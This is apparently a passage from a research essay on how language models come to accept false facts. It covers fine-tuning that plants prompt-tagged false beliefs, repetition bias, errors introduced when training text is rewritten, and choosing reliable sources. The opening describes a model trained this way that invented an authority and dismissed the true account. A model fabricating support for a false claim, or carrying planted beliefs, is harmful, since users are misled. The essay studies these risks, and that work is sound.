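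A model can learn to accept false claims that it has read only once, in a prompt. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) fine-tuned the small open model Qwen3-8B on many false facts, using 200 to 500 documents about each. They put the relevant fact in a special tag before each document, then tested the model with new false facts in the same tag. On simple questions, the original model acted on the new fact without citing the prompt in 9% of its answers. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. In one response, the model invented an authority to support the claim and dismissed the true account as outdated.

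The same study also trained 25 separate models, each on 10,000 documents about one false fact. These models held to the claim more firmly when a user objected, but they also lost much of their ability to tell real entities from invented ones. Side effects like this may depend on model size. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that training on a false claim also shifted unrelated beliefs in a 3-billion-parameter model, but much less in an 8-billion-parameter one.

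### Repetition and contradiction

Repetition is easier to separate from independent support in a prompt, where every text can have a labelled source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about a fictional person, place or product. The models generally favored a table from a government agency over one from a social media user. The researchers then strengthened the social media side in three ways and measured the average change in preference.

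| Support for the social media claim | Change in preference, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The same table twice, from the same user | 30 |
| The same table twice, from two different users | 34 |
| One table, attributed to two users | 6 |

By the Bayesian calculation, the first change should be zero, and the other two should be equal because each adds one independent source. Instead, nearly all the effect came from printing the table twice. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually didn't restore the original preference.

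Schuster and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer whether or not a table was repeated. Together with a prompt about credibility, this cut the effect of repetition by 78–79% in two comparisons and kept most of the model's preferences between sources. It also reduced the difference between the model's responses to two users in separate tables and two users in one table, as it should. A similar method might work for training text, but the developer would need to know which texts share a source.

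Models are also inconsistent about which source to favor when texts in a prompt contradict each other. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), no model always chose the trustworthy source, and Llama models strongly favored whichever source came first. Models still do better with two conflicting texts than with one false text alone, according to *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (2025). When a singleton's only source is wrong, however, the corpus contains no correct version to compare it with.

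When the training text contains both correct and wrong versions, which one the model favors may depend on whether the errors follow a pattern. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small transformers from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He compared the probability of the correct solution with that of every wrong solution his error generator could produce. A model that just copied the training frequencies would give the correct solution a 50% share.

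With random errors, the share was 59% in the largest of the four main models (86 million parameters), and smaller models showed no preference for correct solutions. When one false rule produced all the errors of a given type, the share stayed between 43.5% and 48.8% at every size. It was below 50% mainly because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter. So the largest model partly filtered out random errors, but not consistent ones.

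Rewrites of a wrong page all give the same wrong date, so they are consistent errors. The comparison with arithmetic is imperfect because a model can learn the rules of arithmetic from other problems. Arbitrary facts don't follow such rules, so we should expect even less filtering than Krestnikov found.

### Mistakes made in rewriting

The rewriting model can also introduce errors, such as changing a date or confusing two people with the same name. How far an error spreads depends on how the developer makes the rewrites. Suppose the small world's original documents are all correct, each of the 2,207 singletons gets four rewrites, and the rewriting model has a 3% chance of changing the fact.

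| How the developer makes the four rewrites | Singletons with any wrong version | Singletons with more wrong versions than right ones |
|---|---|---|
| Each from the original, with independent mistakes | 253 | Fewer than 1 |
| Each from the previous rewrite | 253 | 130 |
| Each from the original, but a mistake affects all four | 66 | 66 |

If each rewrite starts from the original and mistakes are independent, the correct versions nearly always outnumber the wrong ones. In a chain, an early mistake passes into every later version. The last row could arise if the rewriting model associates a name with a more famous person and substitutes that person's birthday every time. These errors are the hardest to detect by comparing rewrites, because the rewrites all give the same wrong date.

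The 3% is an assumption, but measurements of a similar task suggest it is reasonable. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) checked claims in the summaries that Google shows above its search results against the full text of the cited pages. The cited pages contradicted 2.7% of the claims and didn't mention another 7.0%. These rates are only a rough guide, because the summaries answer questions from several pages rather than paraphrasing one.

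In *RePro*, Yu and Xiong (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small model to rewrite training text, rewarding it for high-quality text that stayed close to the original in meaning, structure and length. They checked 30,000 documents and found that the rewrites preserved 95% of the original key points, while the rest were missing or contradicted. Their method reduced omissions by up to 92% compared with simply prompting a model to rewrite.

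Faithful rewriting also produced better models. A model with 400 million parameters, trained on a mixture that included these rewrites, averaged 0.217 on 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.195 when the researchers rewarded only the quality of the rewrites, and 0.189 when the model was trained on original text alone.

The reward for preserving meaning requires only that an automatic similarity score be at least 0.65. A rewrite that changes one digit in a birthday would probably pass. The check on key points would catch that change, but it covers only the points in the original, so it misses facts that the rewriting model adds. To catch both kinds of error, a developer has to check every date, name and number in the original against the rewrite, and every one in the rewrite against the original.

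Web searches are less useful for checking singletons, because they may find only the original page or nothing. The fact-checking prompt in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) counts vague or unverifiable claims as true, to avoid false alarms. If used to filter rewrites, that rule would let through most invented details about obscure people. Checking a rewrite against its source won't catch the source's own errors, since a faithful rewrite repeats them.

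### Choosing reliable documents first

A developer can reply that this is a reason to choose reliable documents before rewriting them, so that the rewrites can help the model learn claims that deserve more confidence. The Bayesian calculation supports this. If the page about the bankruptcy comes from a site that is right 95% of the time instead of 80%, the justified confidence rises from 31% to 68%, and at 99% reliability it rises to 92%. In the small world, reducing the share of wrong documents from 5% to 1% lowers the share of false texts in the corpus after targeted rewriting from 12% to 2.6%.

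The experimental evidence is encouraging but indirect. *Recycling the Web* (2025) compared models trained on the best tenth of their web text with models that also trained on the best tenth of the rewritten text. For models with 7 billion parameters, adding the rewritten text raised accuracy from 23.4% to 26.6% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and from 51.3% to 54.3% on questions about world knowledge. So the benefits outweighed any errors that rewriting added, at least on these tests. But common misconceptions and well-known facts appear on many pages, so the results are weak evidence about singletons. Some of the gain may also have come from the rewriting model's own knowledge.

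These researchers selected text for quality, which doesn't guarantee reliability, because a well-written page can give the wrong date. Yu and Xiong's method still achieved 77% of its gain when they excluded rewrites of the highest-quality pages, so most of the benefit didn't depend on those pages. Their tests measure general ability, so a model could improve on them while learning wrong birthdays.

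A developer could select reliable sites by checking how often each site is right about facts that independent pages also state, and using that rate to estimate the reliability of its singletons. This assumes that the site is as accurate about obscure facts as about well-known ones. Requiring a second source for every fact would be safer, but it would remove all the singletons, true and false. In the small world with 5% errors, that would eliminate the 500 false statements but raise the missing mass from 0.23 to 0.45.
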